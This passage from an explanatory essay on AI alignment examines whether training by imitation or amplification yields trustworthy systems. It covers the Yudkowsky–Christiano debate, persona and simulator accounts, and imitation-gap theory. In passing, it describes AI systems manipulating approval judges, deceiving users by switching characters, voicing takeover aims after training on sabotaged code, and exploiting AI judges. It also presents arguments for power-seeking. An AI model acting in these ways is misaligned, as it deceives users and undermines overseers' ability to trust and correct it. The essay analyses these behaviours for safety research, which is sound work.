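Yudkowsky's first major objection is to the second step. If many good people each carried out one small operation of a computer program by hand, the program could be planning something terrible without any of them knowing. Their goodness would not prevent this, because people can apply their values only to what they understand. He calls such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules.

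In the version of the proposal that Yudkowsky was criticising, each simulated person works for only a day. He asks how people who can master algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, one that requires a real understanding of calculus. If none of them can understand the method, only the system as a whole does, and it isn't clear how anyone's values would govern what the system does with it.

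In reply, Christiano agrees that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful optimisation process, and says he isn't assuming that good parts always make a good whole. He thinks misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimisation, and he wants to start with weak agents that do none of them. Developers would then repeatedly combine these agents in ways that add ability without adding dangerous optimisation. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can safely split up difficult thinking, and he hopes experiments on simple tasks will help settle it.

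This reply makes safety depend on how the people work as well as on who they are. In a post defending imitative amplification, Hubinger suggested telling them not to run arbitrary programs. He argued that if this made the system less capable, that would be a competitiveness problem, not an alignment problem. A commenter pointed out that HCH would be trivially safe if the people were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it safe means little without specifying how capable it is. Hubinger accepted this and said he expected carefully instructed people to be more likely to fall short on ability than to be misaligned. That may be true, but the proposal needs a team that is both safe and more capable than its members.

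### Copies of imperfect copies

The third step is that copying preserves trust. Yudkowsky agrees that it would if the copy were exact, which is why Christiano's work excited him. If the copy is inexact, whether it can be trusted depends on the kind of error the student makes. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would probably be safe, but a copy that merely passes for human in conversation could differ from a human in any way that people fail to notice.

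He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. The program would pass any test of whether it solves the cube. An honest programmer would never write it, nor would an exact copy of one, but an approximate copy might.

Errors can also build up, because each student learns from a team that contains earlier students. Suppose that in the permutation task X makes a copying error 1% of the time at each level, and that any wrong subanswer makes the result wrong. X is then right 99% of the time on second powers. A fourth power requires two correct second powers and another correct copy, so X is right 97% of the time. At the fifth level, which covers 32nd powers, X is right only 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect, in which the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X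 was at the level below, though X still learned the tasks well.

An error in values might grow like this, or later rounds might correct it. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Let eₙ be the size of the error after n rounds:

eₙ₊₁ = r·eₙ + d

Here d is the new error that each round of copying adds, and r is the factor by which each round multiplies the old error. If d is 1 and r is 0.5, the total error never goes above 2. If r is 1.5 instead, the total passes 100 in the tenth round.

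Whether r is below 1 may depend on how a slightly flawed student responds to correction. Christiano wants students to be *corrigible*, meaning that they accept and even help with people's attempts to correct them. A nearly corrigible student might help people repair its remaining flaws, and the errors would then shrink. A commenter on the exchange thought this was probably one of the two men's main disagreements. There is no evidence about r from real systems, and the toy tasks can't provide any because they contain no values to correct.

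Christiano doesn't expect near-perfect copies either. He agrees with Yudkowsky that imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them, just as playing Go exactly like a historical master would be harder than beating him. He relies instead on two safeguards. One is a smarter overseer that can see enough of the student's thinking to recognise when an action has a harmful hidden purpose. The other is methods for finding situations in which the student would behave very badly, or for showing that there are none. With both, an imperfect student might make many mistakes without working against people.

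He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely give up hope for the approach. This is a big concession because it means copying a trusted team isn't enough to produce a trustworthy student.

### From copying answers to earning approval

In *imitative amplification*, the student learns to give the answer the team would give. In *approval-based amplification*, the student proposes answers, and training rewards the ones the team approves of. Christiano moved from the first towards the second. In a 2018 paper, he, Shlegeris and Amodei already expected that, in many important applications, developers would learn a reward function from the team and train the student to maximise it.

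A comment under Hubinger's post gives a second-hand explanation of the change, summarising a private email discussion between its writer, Christiano, Hubinger and the researcher William Saunders. According to the comment, Christiano thought imitation has a big problem once the team becomes too capable for the student to copy. The student's closest match might then be a bad one, as with the copycat, unless developers had a sophisticated way of measuring closeness.

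For example, a team might write a 40-step proof when the student can reliably manage only ten steps. A student trained to imitate might produce 40 lines that look like the team's proof but contain serious mistakes. A student trained on approval could do better by proving a simpler result correctly and admitting that it can't prove the rest.

The commenter suggested that the team could simplify its answers, as teachers do for children. It could try harder material, go back to easier material when the student stopped learning, and then try a different explanation. Christiano hadn't replied to the suggestion.

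A serious disadvantage of training on approval is that the student learns whatever earns approval, which may include misleading the judges, whereas an imitator has no reason to impress the team. Yudkowsky expects a system much smarter than its judges to manipulate them. Hubinger similarly argues that imitation ultimately leads towards a tree of humans, while approval leads towards a tree in which humans alternate with models trained to win their approval. Christiano and Saunders thought the approval-based version could also be safe, but Saunders had yet to give the group a fuller argument for this.

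Saunders preferred imitation where possible, but thought approval might make some tasks much easier. Another commenter under Hubinger's post doubted that imitation could avoid the problem entirely. To find better ways of splitting up questions than the ones they already knew, people in the tree might have to search through many candidates for the one they most approved of. The system would then be optimising for human approval even though its student had learned only by imitation.

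## The argument that predicting a wise agent does not make a system wise

Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation and Christiano's case for amplification both depend on the student coming to resemble its teacher. Yudkowsky thinks this misdescribes the training task. A language model is trained to predict a writer's next words, and in 2023 he pointed out that this can be much harder than writing them. A system that becomes good at the harder task need not work the way the writer does or share the writer's goals.

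### Predicting and writing are different jobs

Suppose a web page lists numbers in threes: the product of two primes, then the primes themselves. The person who made the list chose 89 and 97, multiplied them, and typed 8,633 first. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict "89". This is manageable with small primes. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product.

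Suppose the writer picks from the 1,229 primes below 10,000. A student that can't use the product gives each prime the same probability, so each prediction of the first prime adds about 7.1 to its total log loss. A student that can factor the product adds at most about 0.7, because it only has to guess which of the two primes comes first. Training therefore pushes the student towards factoring, a skill the writer never used.

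Ordinary text contains many milder cases. Scientists copy their results from their instruments, but a model that predicts the results section has to foresee how the experiment came out. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. When a writer makes a mistake, the model has to work out which mistake this particular writer would make.

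In most of these cases the writer knows something that isn't in the text yet. A language model teacher may not have this advantage. If both models read the same text and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, the student can get the best possible score just by doing what the teacher does. The teacher regains the advantage if it reasons in private and the student sees only the answer. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for human writing, which makes up much of a base model's training data, and weaker for distilling one model into another.

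### An actor who doesn't share the character's motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a system that predicts another agent to an actor. An actor who knew someone very well could play that person and make all their usual mistakes at the right moments, without being prone to them herself. She could also play a generous person without being generous.

A student that learns to predict a wise and benevolent teacher needs an accurate understanding of what the teacher would do. It doesn't obviously need to share the teacher's values, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. If the comparison is right, a better teacher gives the student more knowledge and better behavior but not better motives, and the difference would show only when the student had a reason to stop imitating the teacher.

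### A harder task doesn't imply an alien mind

Yudkowsky drew two conclusions from the difficulty of predicting human text, and they need different support. The first is that training keeps rewarding improvement after the student reaches the writer's level. The second is that it would be surprising if a network learned to predict human text by thinking as people do, because prediction is a different and harder task than being human.

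The list of primes shows that the task has no ceiling at the human level. In a detailed reply, one writer accepted this but disputed that it implies an alien mind. Human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and that task has no ceiling either. The physicists who found the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict the patterns that enormous numbers of particle collisions would leave in a detector. If an open-ended prediction task guaranteed inhuman thinking, people would think inhumanly too.

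The critic argued that the limits set by a system's data, structure and available computation matter more. A system with limited resources would devote little of them to predicting nonsense words or random slips, even though predicting these would lower its loss. But the easiest way to predict systematic mistakes may be to reason as badly as the writer did. For example, if a child forgets to carry when adding 17 and 25, the simplest way to predict the answer, 32, is to add without carrying.

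Christiano made a related point with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do that, so it would be misleading to describe it as trained on a problem harder than most of mathematics. We can infer little about a system from the difficulty of a perfect score if its own score is far from perfect.

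Yudkowsky answered that he had been addressing people who think a model can't become smarter than the humans whose text it learns from. He agreed that the machine's task is not harder in principle than the tasks people evolved to solve. This concession does not undermine his conclusion about ability, but the conclusion about minds needs another argument.

Predicting a wise agent might still not make a system wise, because networks differ from brains in many ways. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare numbers. Typists aren't aware of doing anything similar, but the essay also cites research on the cells that help people track their location,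 which seem to rely on about equally strange geometry. Strange mechanisms at this level therefore don't rule out ordinary thoughts and values.

### Where the actor's own goals would come from

Unlike an actress, who has her own ambitions before she takes a part, a network starts with random parameters, so a sceptic has to explain how it would acquire aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter examine two explanations that they trace to Yudkowsky.

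One argument, called the Attention Director argument, is that predicting well requires decisions about what to think about, and those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and all its resources. The conclusion is that the part of the network that directs attention will realise this and try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, which makes world conquest an odd way to pursue it. They mainly argue from what this part of the network would believe about its own choices. It could believe that its choices affect only the calculation it belongs to, up to the moment the prediction comes out, or that they also alter a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because computers are built so that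 a calculation doesn't disturb its surroundings. The first belief is much simpler, and an agent that held it would see no way to gain power.

A critic might say that anything able to predict people must know a lot about the Earth, which includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that an agent has to work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make. Knowledge of the actual world doesn't cover those choices. The agent would have to add a link from each possible choice to some change in the world, which makes the belief more complicated.

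This argument is fairly convincing for a student that learns from fixed recordings, since its predictions cannot change the next recorded word. It is less convincing for other kinds of training. In on-policy distillation, the student reads back its own earlier words, so it observes that its choices have later effects. A student that learns by running commands on a computer observes effects outside its own calculation, and a belief that ignored those effects would fit the data badly.

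*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* suggests a different weakness in the Attention Director argument. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. A network trained to predict may likewise not have prediction as a goal. This is only partly reassuring, because the same example shows that a training process can produce minds whose aims differ from what it selected for.

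The other explanation, the Rational Subroutine argument, is that a student that can predict people who plan must be able to simulate planning, and so contains a planner. That planner will probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its goals.

Cohen and Hutter repeat their answer to Krueger, that predicting human data requires only human-style planning. They also think the argument confuses a plan with an action. A planner needs a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes, the planner returns a sequence of keystrokes that would send certain emails and make certain payments. The plan has no such effects until something types the keystrokes. The student only uses the plan to help predict what somebody would do next.

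Many language models now have tools that run the commands they write, so their output can affect the world directly. Tools don't remove the separation Cohen and Hutter rely on, which is between a plan simulated inside the network and the network's output. As long as the student only imitates, a simulated plan reaches the output only if the person it is imitating would have acted on it.

### Imitation first or optimisation first

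Christiano agrees that "predictor" is the right description, and he expects a sufficiently good predictor to think in very inhuman ways. He considers it a separate matter whether systems will reach that point before they transform society. *Optimisation* here means searching for whatever best achieves a goal, and a student could combine it with imitation in two ways:

- **Imitation upstream of optimisation.** The student solves problems because it copies the steps that people take to solve them.
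- **Optimisation upstream of imitation.** The student pursues a goal by its own methods, and imitates people because doing so serves the goal.

In Yudkowsky's argument, the actor is produced by optimisation. A student produced by imitation would be more likely to pick up human restraint along with human methods, since both appear in the behaviour it copies.

Christiano suggested a test in which a model first predicts how a news story will turn out, then writes what a careful person would think, step by step, about the same question. If the written reasoning leads to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human thought. He noted that direct prediction is better in some respects, because models absorb a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories. Still, he judged that the language models of the time owed their abilities mainly to imitation, because it was much easier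 to get a solution by having the model imitate a person solving the problem than by setting up a task where the model had to solve the problem to predict what a person would say.

A student could become superhuman while still only imitating, either by imitating people much faster than they work or by imitating an amplified team. So the sceptic can't infer from a model's ability alone that its optimisation goes beyond imitation.

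One participant in the debate expected learners to change eventually from copying a person directly to deducing how people behave. A human brain is very complicated to describe, but it isn't random, and a capable enough reasoner could infer many of its features from the pressures under which it evolved. A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore end up with such a reasoner instead of a direct copy. Another participant doubted that a network has enough computation per prediction to run one. The proponent thought it believable that existing models hadn't reached this stage, but couldn't say how capable a model would have to be to reach it.

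### A character learned from human writing

A system that predicts a wise agent may have no motives of its own, unlike an actor playing a part. In 2022, a writer known as janus described models trained by prediction as *simulators*. The laws of physics govern people but don't have people's goals. Similarly, the network supplies the rule for continuing a text, and any goals belong to the characters in it.

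Yudkowsky also rejected this label. He guessed that most of the mental work goes into figuring out who is speaking and what they are thinking, and little into being that person. Others saw no conflict, since a network that only gives probabilities is a predictor, but a character begins to speak when a program repeatedly picks a word and adds it to the text.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, give a more specific account of this idea. They propose that a base model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or *personas*, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They recommend predicting what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would have responded that way.

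This explains the results of an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security holes when users had asked for ordinary code. In unrelated conversations, the model then produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more plausible. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the user's request openly asked for insecure code, because a helpful person would have done as requested.

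Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. One team found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Another team found a direction in a network's activity that marks the Assistant. This direction already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to recognise than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

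If the account is right, a student might infer a wise teacher's general character from its transcripts and carry that character into new situations, which would come close to inheriting the teacher's values. But the student would choose from characters it already knows, and none of them might closely match a teacher that is wiser than anyone in human literature or has no human motives. The student could then settle on a familiar character who would have written similar transcripts for different reasons. Marks and colleagues want developers to add descriptions of AIs with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off.

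They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains, and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off, which is close to Yudkowsky's actor. At the other extreme, it resembles an operating system, which runs the characters but has no aims of its own.

A system that simulates only trustworthy characters may still be untrustworthy, because a simple mechanism might choose which character speaks in a way that serves an aim none of them has. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to speak as Alice and switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users even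 though neither character lies.

Some observations count against both extremes. Outside the conversation format, a trained assistant usually behaves like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, which isn't what one would expect from an agent that always pursues its own goals.

A coin-toss experiment suggests otherwise. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, a probability puzzle, and one that it strongly dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. When the model completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it chose the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. So later training had also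 affected how the model completed the user's lines, not just the Assistant's.

Marks and colleagues think this result is consistent with either extreme. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other voices. Either way, the preference that leaked was the Assistant's own dislike of causing harm, which we would have no particular reason to expect if the network were an actor with unrelated motives.

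### Human motives that may not last

The optimists could be right about present models and wrong about later ones, as Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitating people, and that they aren't ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't. He rejects Yudkowsky's predictor argument and describes it as more pessimistic than his own view.

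Byrnes knows of only one other way for an AI to do impressive things, which is to want some outcome and search for actions that bring it about. He calls this consequentialism, and he expects it to make an AI ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent that. For example, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught lying. He also thinks that imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge, so anyone who builds a superintelligence will have to rely on consequentialism, whether by changing language models or by replacing them.

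Byrnes's main thought experiment is a sealed box containing millions of language models and a virtual world, opened after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity built all its science and industry without outside help, and Byrnes asks what it would take for the models to do something comparable. They would have no human text about the new sciences to copy. They would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep, and he argues that errors would pile up unless that decision depended on results. Over the centuries, what the models learned from results would far outweigh what they had learned from people. He believes the language models of early 2026 couldn't do this at all.

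Commenters objected that human inventors also learn from results, and that social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A good enough imitator of inventors might copy those instincts too. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate someone who has spent a month learning a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself well enough to create a subject nobody has written about.

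In reply to a commenter who proposed repeating the training in good character for as long as the model keeps learning, he said that this training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are. A model that has drifted far from human writing might no longer connect promising to be honest with being honest. If developers used a fixed AI judge instead, a model under strong pressure to satisfy the judge would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

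Byrnes's argument depends heavily on his claim that abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and a commenter pointed out that developers were using more and more reinforcement learning. Developers greatly expanded the later stages of training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not found their persona account any less useful during that year. This is mild evidence that human-like character survives more of this training than Byrnes might expect. But it is the informal impression of one company's researchers, and they think that training on a much larger scale could still give models goals that don't belong to any persona.

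### Observations that would separate these views

Kind and sensible answers in everyday use don't help to choose between the views, because a good actor and a sincere character would both give them.

A stable aim that appeared whichever character the model was playing would be evidence of an actor behind the characters, provided that developers had never rewarded that aim and no character in the training text would plausibly have it. Christiano's test could also provide evidence over time. If newer models solved hard problems better by direct prediction than by anything resembling human reasoning, optimisation would probably be shifting from the reasoning that the model imitates to the process that produces the imitation.

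The persona account would gain support if models kept misbehaving in ways familiar from people or fiction, such as out of resentment or ambition. It would gain more if researchers could use a training example's apparent author to predict how training on it would change a model in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations. It would lose support if a model pursued long plans using internal mechanisms that shared nothing with those it uses to represent people.

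Testing Byrnes's position would require two models of equal ability, one that learned its research skills from records of scientists at work and one that learned them from rewards for results. He should expect the model trained on rewards to be more willing to deceive and cheat, and the difference to grow as that model moved into subjects with no human literature. If the model kept its original character through a long period of such training, he would probably be wrong.

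## Students that cannot do what their teachers do

A student often can't act as its teacher does, however well it learns, although much of this debate assumes that it could. It may lack the teacher's abilities, or it may not see what the teacher sees. It may also make small mistakes that take it into situations the teacher never had to handle. Training then produces a substitute for the teacher's behaviour that can be much worse than the best the student could have done, even when the teacher is excellent and means well.

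### The robot that always fails

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano illustrates his main objection to the copycat with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. In 95% of trials, the person stacks the blocks in about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, and it can also fail in nearly the same way as the person.

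The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never stacks them slowly, so the usual measures of similarity rank this as the worst option:

| | Person | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast success | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow success | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapse | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of matching the person | | 5% | 0% |
| KL(robot‖person) | | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |

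For the robot that always fails, the KL divergence is 1 × ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For the slow robot it is infinite, because the person's policy gives slow success a probability of 0. Even an occasional slow success makes it infinite, so mixing the two policies doesn't make it finite. An observer guessing whether the person or a robot was at work would also find the failing robot harder to identify, because the person sometimes collapses too but never succeeds slowly.

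The table uses reverse KL. Forward KL, which behaviour cloning minimises, is infinite for both robots because neither ever stacks the blocks in three seconds, so it gives no reason to prefer the slow robot.

The ranking reverses if the developer compares only the outcomes. The person's blocks end up stacked 95% of the time. The slow robot's divergence from this is ln(1 / 0.95), or about 0.05 nats, while the failing robot's is still 3.0. But somebody first has to decide that the pile matters and the speed doesn't. That is easy with blocks, but in medicine or diplomacy, knowing which differences matter is a large part of the good judgement that the student was supposed to learn from the teacher.

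Christiano concludes that imitation in practice doesn't guarantee that the system will do only what its user would do. He adds that we shouldn't want such a guarantee, since the best thing the robot can do is something the person never does.

### Following an example and taking advice

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem. Gary Watson imagined a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. Michael Smith later used the case to argue that people should do what their ideal self would advise them to do, even when the ideal self would do something else. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. If the real player got that close, he might hit the winner, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court.

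A robot trained by imitation learning copies what the person does as closely as it can, and the blocks fall down. A good adviser would have told it to take more time. Such advice depends on knowing the student's limits, and demonstrations made without a particular student in mind don't contain that information.

The gap in ability matters for values as well as skill. A surgeon with steady hands may be right to attempt a risky operation that one with shaky hands should refuse, and both decisions serve the patient. So a less capable student that shares its teacher's values will sometimes have to do things the teacher never does, and training it to match the teacher's actions will penalize it for them.

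### Teachers who know too much

A student can also have all the ability it needs and still fail because its teacher acts on information the student lacks. The resulting shortfall is called the *imitation gap*. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game called Poisoned Doors.

A player faces N doors and opens one. The first door needs a code and hides a reward of 1. The code never changes, so a player can learn it by trial and error. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest carries a penalty of 2.

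The teacher knows where the 2 is and always opens that door. A player without this knowledge should enter the code and take the certain 1. But a student that copies the teacher sees it open door 2 in some games and door 4 in others, and never sees it open the first door. It learns to pick at random among the N − 1 doors that need no code. Its average reward is:

(2 − 2(N − 2)) / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3) / (N − 1)

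The student loses an average of 0.67 per game with four doors and 1.56 with ten, while the teacher earns 2 every time. More demonstrations won't help, because a random choice is already the student's best prediction of what the teacher will do.

Weihs and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When several real situations look the same to the student, perfect imitation gives the average of what the teacher does in them. This average may not be a sensible policy. In another of their examples, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The student can see only a short distance, so it copies the average of "always left" and "always right", and steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is 20 steps away and the student can see one step ahead, this takes 361 steps on average. A student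 that walked to one end, and turned back if the goal wasn't there, would need at most 58. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a paper on training robots to search for objects within a limited budget, warns of the same effect, in that a mixture of an expert's routes need not be a coherent search.

A teacher that already has the information also never shows the student how to find it. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, adapt a classic problem with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening at the doors carries a penalty of 1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows, so it never listens. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, a student that copies it has to guess and averages −45, while one that listens first scores 9. In a more practical example from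 the paper, people picking fruit can feel whether it is ripe, but a robot with only a camera can't. When unsure, the robot should turn the fruit around to see the other side, which a person would rarely need to do.

The same problem could make a language model dishonest. A well-informed, honest teacher answers obscure questions correctly and seldom has to say that it doesn't know. A student without that knowledge can learn from the transcripts only what a typical answer looks like, such as a date in the right century. If it states a date as confidently as its teacher does, it is bluffing. The student would then lack its teacher's honesty, even though every transcript it copied was honest.

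Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, study teachers that use extra information to earn more reward than any policy without it could. They call these teachers "impossibly good" because no learning algorithm can reproduce their behaviour from what the student sees. The student can aim only for the best policy that its own information allows. Walsman and colleagues set out the conditions a teacher must meet for a student to find this policy from advice alone. The teacher's advice in Poisoned Doors isn't enough, because it never recommends the door that the student should open. When a teacher doesn't meet the conditions, the student has to learn partly from rewards.

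### Small mistakes on long tasks

Even a student that has the ability and information it needs may learn imperfectly. For example, a car that has learned to copy a careful driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The driver never let this happen, so the recordings contain few views from that position, and the car's next decision is more likely to be wrong.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how large the student's loss can be. Suppose a task has T steps, the student can lose at most 1 point at each step, and it disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of the steps in the teacher's own recordings. The student's expected loss can then be as high as about T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 points, the most it can lose. A student that agrees with the teacher on 99% of the recorded steps therefore has no guarantee of losing less than the maximum.

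The square appears because there are T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T later steps. For example, a student might follow a mountain path for 100 steps, earning one point for each step on the path, with a 1% chance at each step of leaving it for good. It has a 63% chance of leaving the path, and on average it loses 37 of the 100 points. If it could always get back by the next step, it would lose only 1 point on average.

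In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the student on the teacher's recordings.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, and retrain the student on all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the best student.

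The student now learns what to do near the edge of the road. Its loss is at most about μTε, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If μ is 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, μ can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

DAgger needs a teacher who is available throughout training and a place where the student can make mistakes safely. The teacher's job can also become harder, because correcting the student's mistakes may require steps that are not part of the original task. In an example from *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), the student should heat a mug but has put something else in the microwave, so the teacher must first know to take that object out.

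DAgger also has a more basic limit. It trains the student to do what the teacher would do in the student's situation, which isn't always what the student should do. If asked what he would do in the loser's place, the squash player's ideal self would still say he would shake hands.

### When plain cloning is enough

Behaviour cloning often does better on long tasks than the T²ε bound suggests, and Foster and colleagues explained why. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the student first makes a different choice, its run is one the teacher could have produced. The chance that their choices differ somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether the teacher or the student is acting. The student's expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by R, the total reward at stake.

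A 1% chance of error at every step makes a departure likely in 100 steps. But training with the log loss limits the chance of a departure in the run as a whole. A longer recording contains more decisions by the same teacher, so it also carries more evidence about how the teacher decides. With probability at least 1 − δ:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of recordings and |Π| is the number of policies the student can represent. If the student had a million policies to choose from, about 15,300 recordings would guarantee, with 99% confidence, that it lost no more than 1% of the total reward. T doesn't appear in the formula, so this would be true of a task with 100 steps or one with 100,000.

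When every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger. Foster and colleagues also prove that methods that ask the teacher questions can't improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's shortfall didn't grow as the task got longer. The result was similar but less clear for small language models.

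The guarantee holds only if the student uses the same network at every step, as language models do. If it has to learn a separate policy for each step, the squared penalty returns. Teachers who act partly at random are harder to copy, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows with the square of T. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman and colleagues (2026) argue that on-policy distillation is optimal when the teacher's feedback is noisy.

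The most important condition is that the teacher is realisable, meaning that the student can reproduce it exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this condition fails, and gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. If the best available student's complete responses are at distance d from the teacher's, ordinary training can produce a student at a distance of roughly T × d, where T is the response length in tokens. So even if a student within 0.001 of the teacher exists, training on responses of 1,000 tokens could produce one that behaves very differently.

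Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used by methods like DAgger. A different procedure avoids it in principle but takes far too much computation. These are worst cases, and real teachers may be easier to approximate, but developers can't assume that training will find the best copy the student is capable of.

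### Adding a reward

If the student can't learn what it needs from the teacher, it can try things out and learn from the results. Weihs and colleagues designed a method that decides between the two in each situation. A helper network, which sees only what the student sees, tries to predict the teacher's action. Training then minimises, on average over situations s:

w(s) · (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) · (reward loss)

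The weight w(s) is close to 1 where the helper's prediction matches the teacher, and close to 0 where it doesn't. In Poisoned Doors, the helper can't tell which door the teacher will open, so the student learns from rewards instead. Imitating first and switching to rewards later would be worse than never imitating, because the student would have to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance. Across thirteen tasks, the method outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and simpler ways of combining them.

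This method requires a reward that measures what people want, and developers often turn to imitation because they don't have one. It also relies on that reward in situations where the teacher gives no usable guidance. There, the student's values come from whoever wrote the reward, so the safety argument for imitation doesn't apply.

Vuorio and colleagues infer a reward from the demonstrations instead of writing one by hand, then work out how an agent with less information should pursue it. In the tiger problem, the demonstrations show that the teacher wants gold and avoids tigers, but the developer has to guess the penalty for listening because the teacher never listens. The method also needs a simulator and a list of features that might matter to the teacher. Even then, many different rewards could explain the same demonstrations.

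Inferring a reward can also cause the same problem as in the blocks example. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano considers a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 method looks for a rule that separates the human's play from the AI's, and trains the AI to satisfy it. If the rule is that humans collect stars, the AI would chase stars it can't get and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

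### Meeting halfway

Christiano suggests that the human stop collecting stars. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three players. Hugh, a person, and Arthur, the student, each attempt a task. Eva, another AI system, looks at the results and guesses who produced which. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always succeed at the task.

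In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon notice that only Hugh finishes in three seconds. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds, which Arthur could match by stacking the blocks slowly. The teacher changes its demonstration until the student would do well to copy it.

Only Hugh is trying to achieve anything in the world, while Arthur and Eva are playing a guessing game. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely than it would be if Arthur were pursuing a reward. But Arthur can learn only what Arthur and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can walk but not crawl, and Arthur can crawl but not walk, Arthur won't learn to move at all. The trained system can therefore be much weaker than Hugh, and much weaker than Arthur's own abilities would allow.

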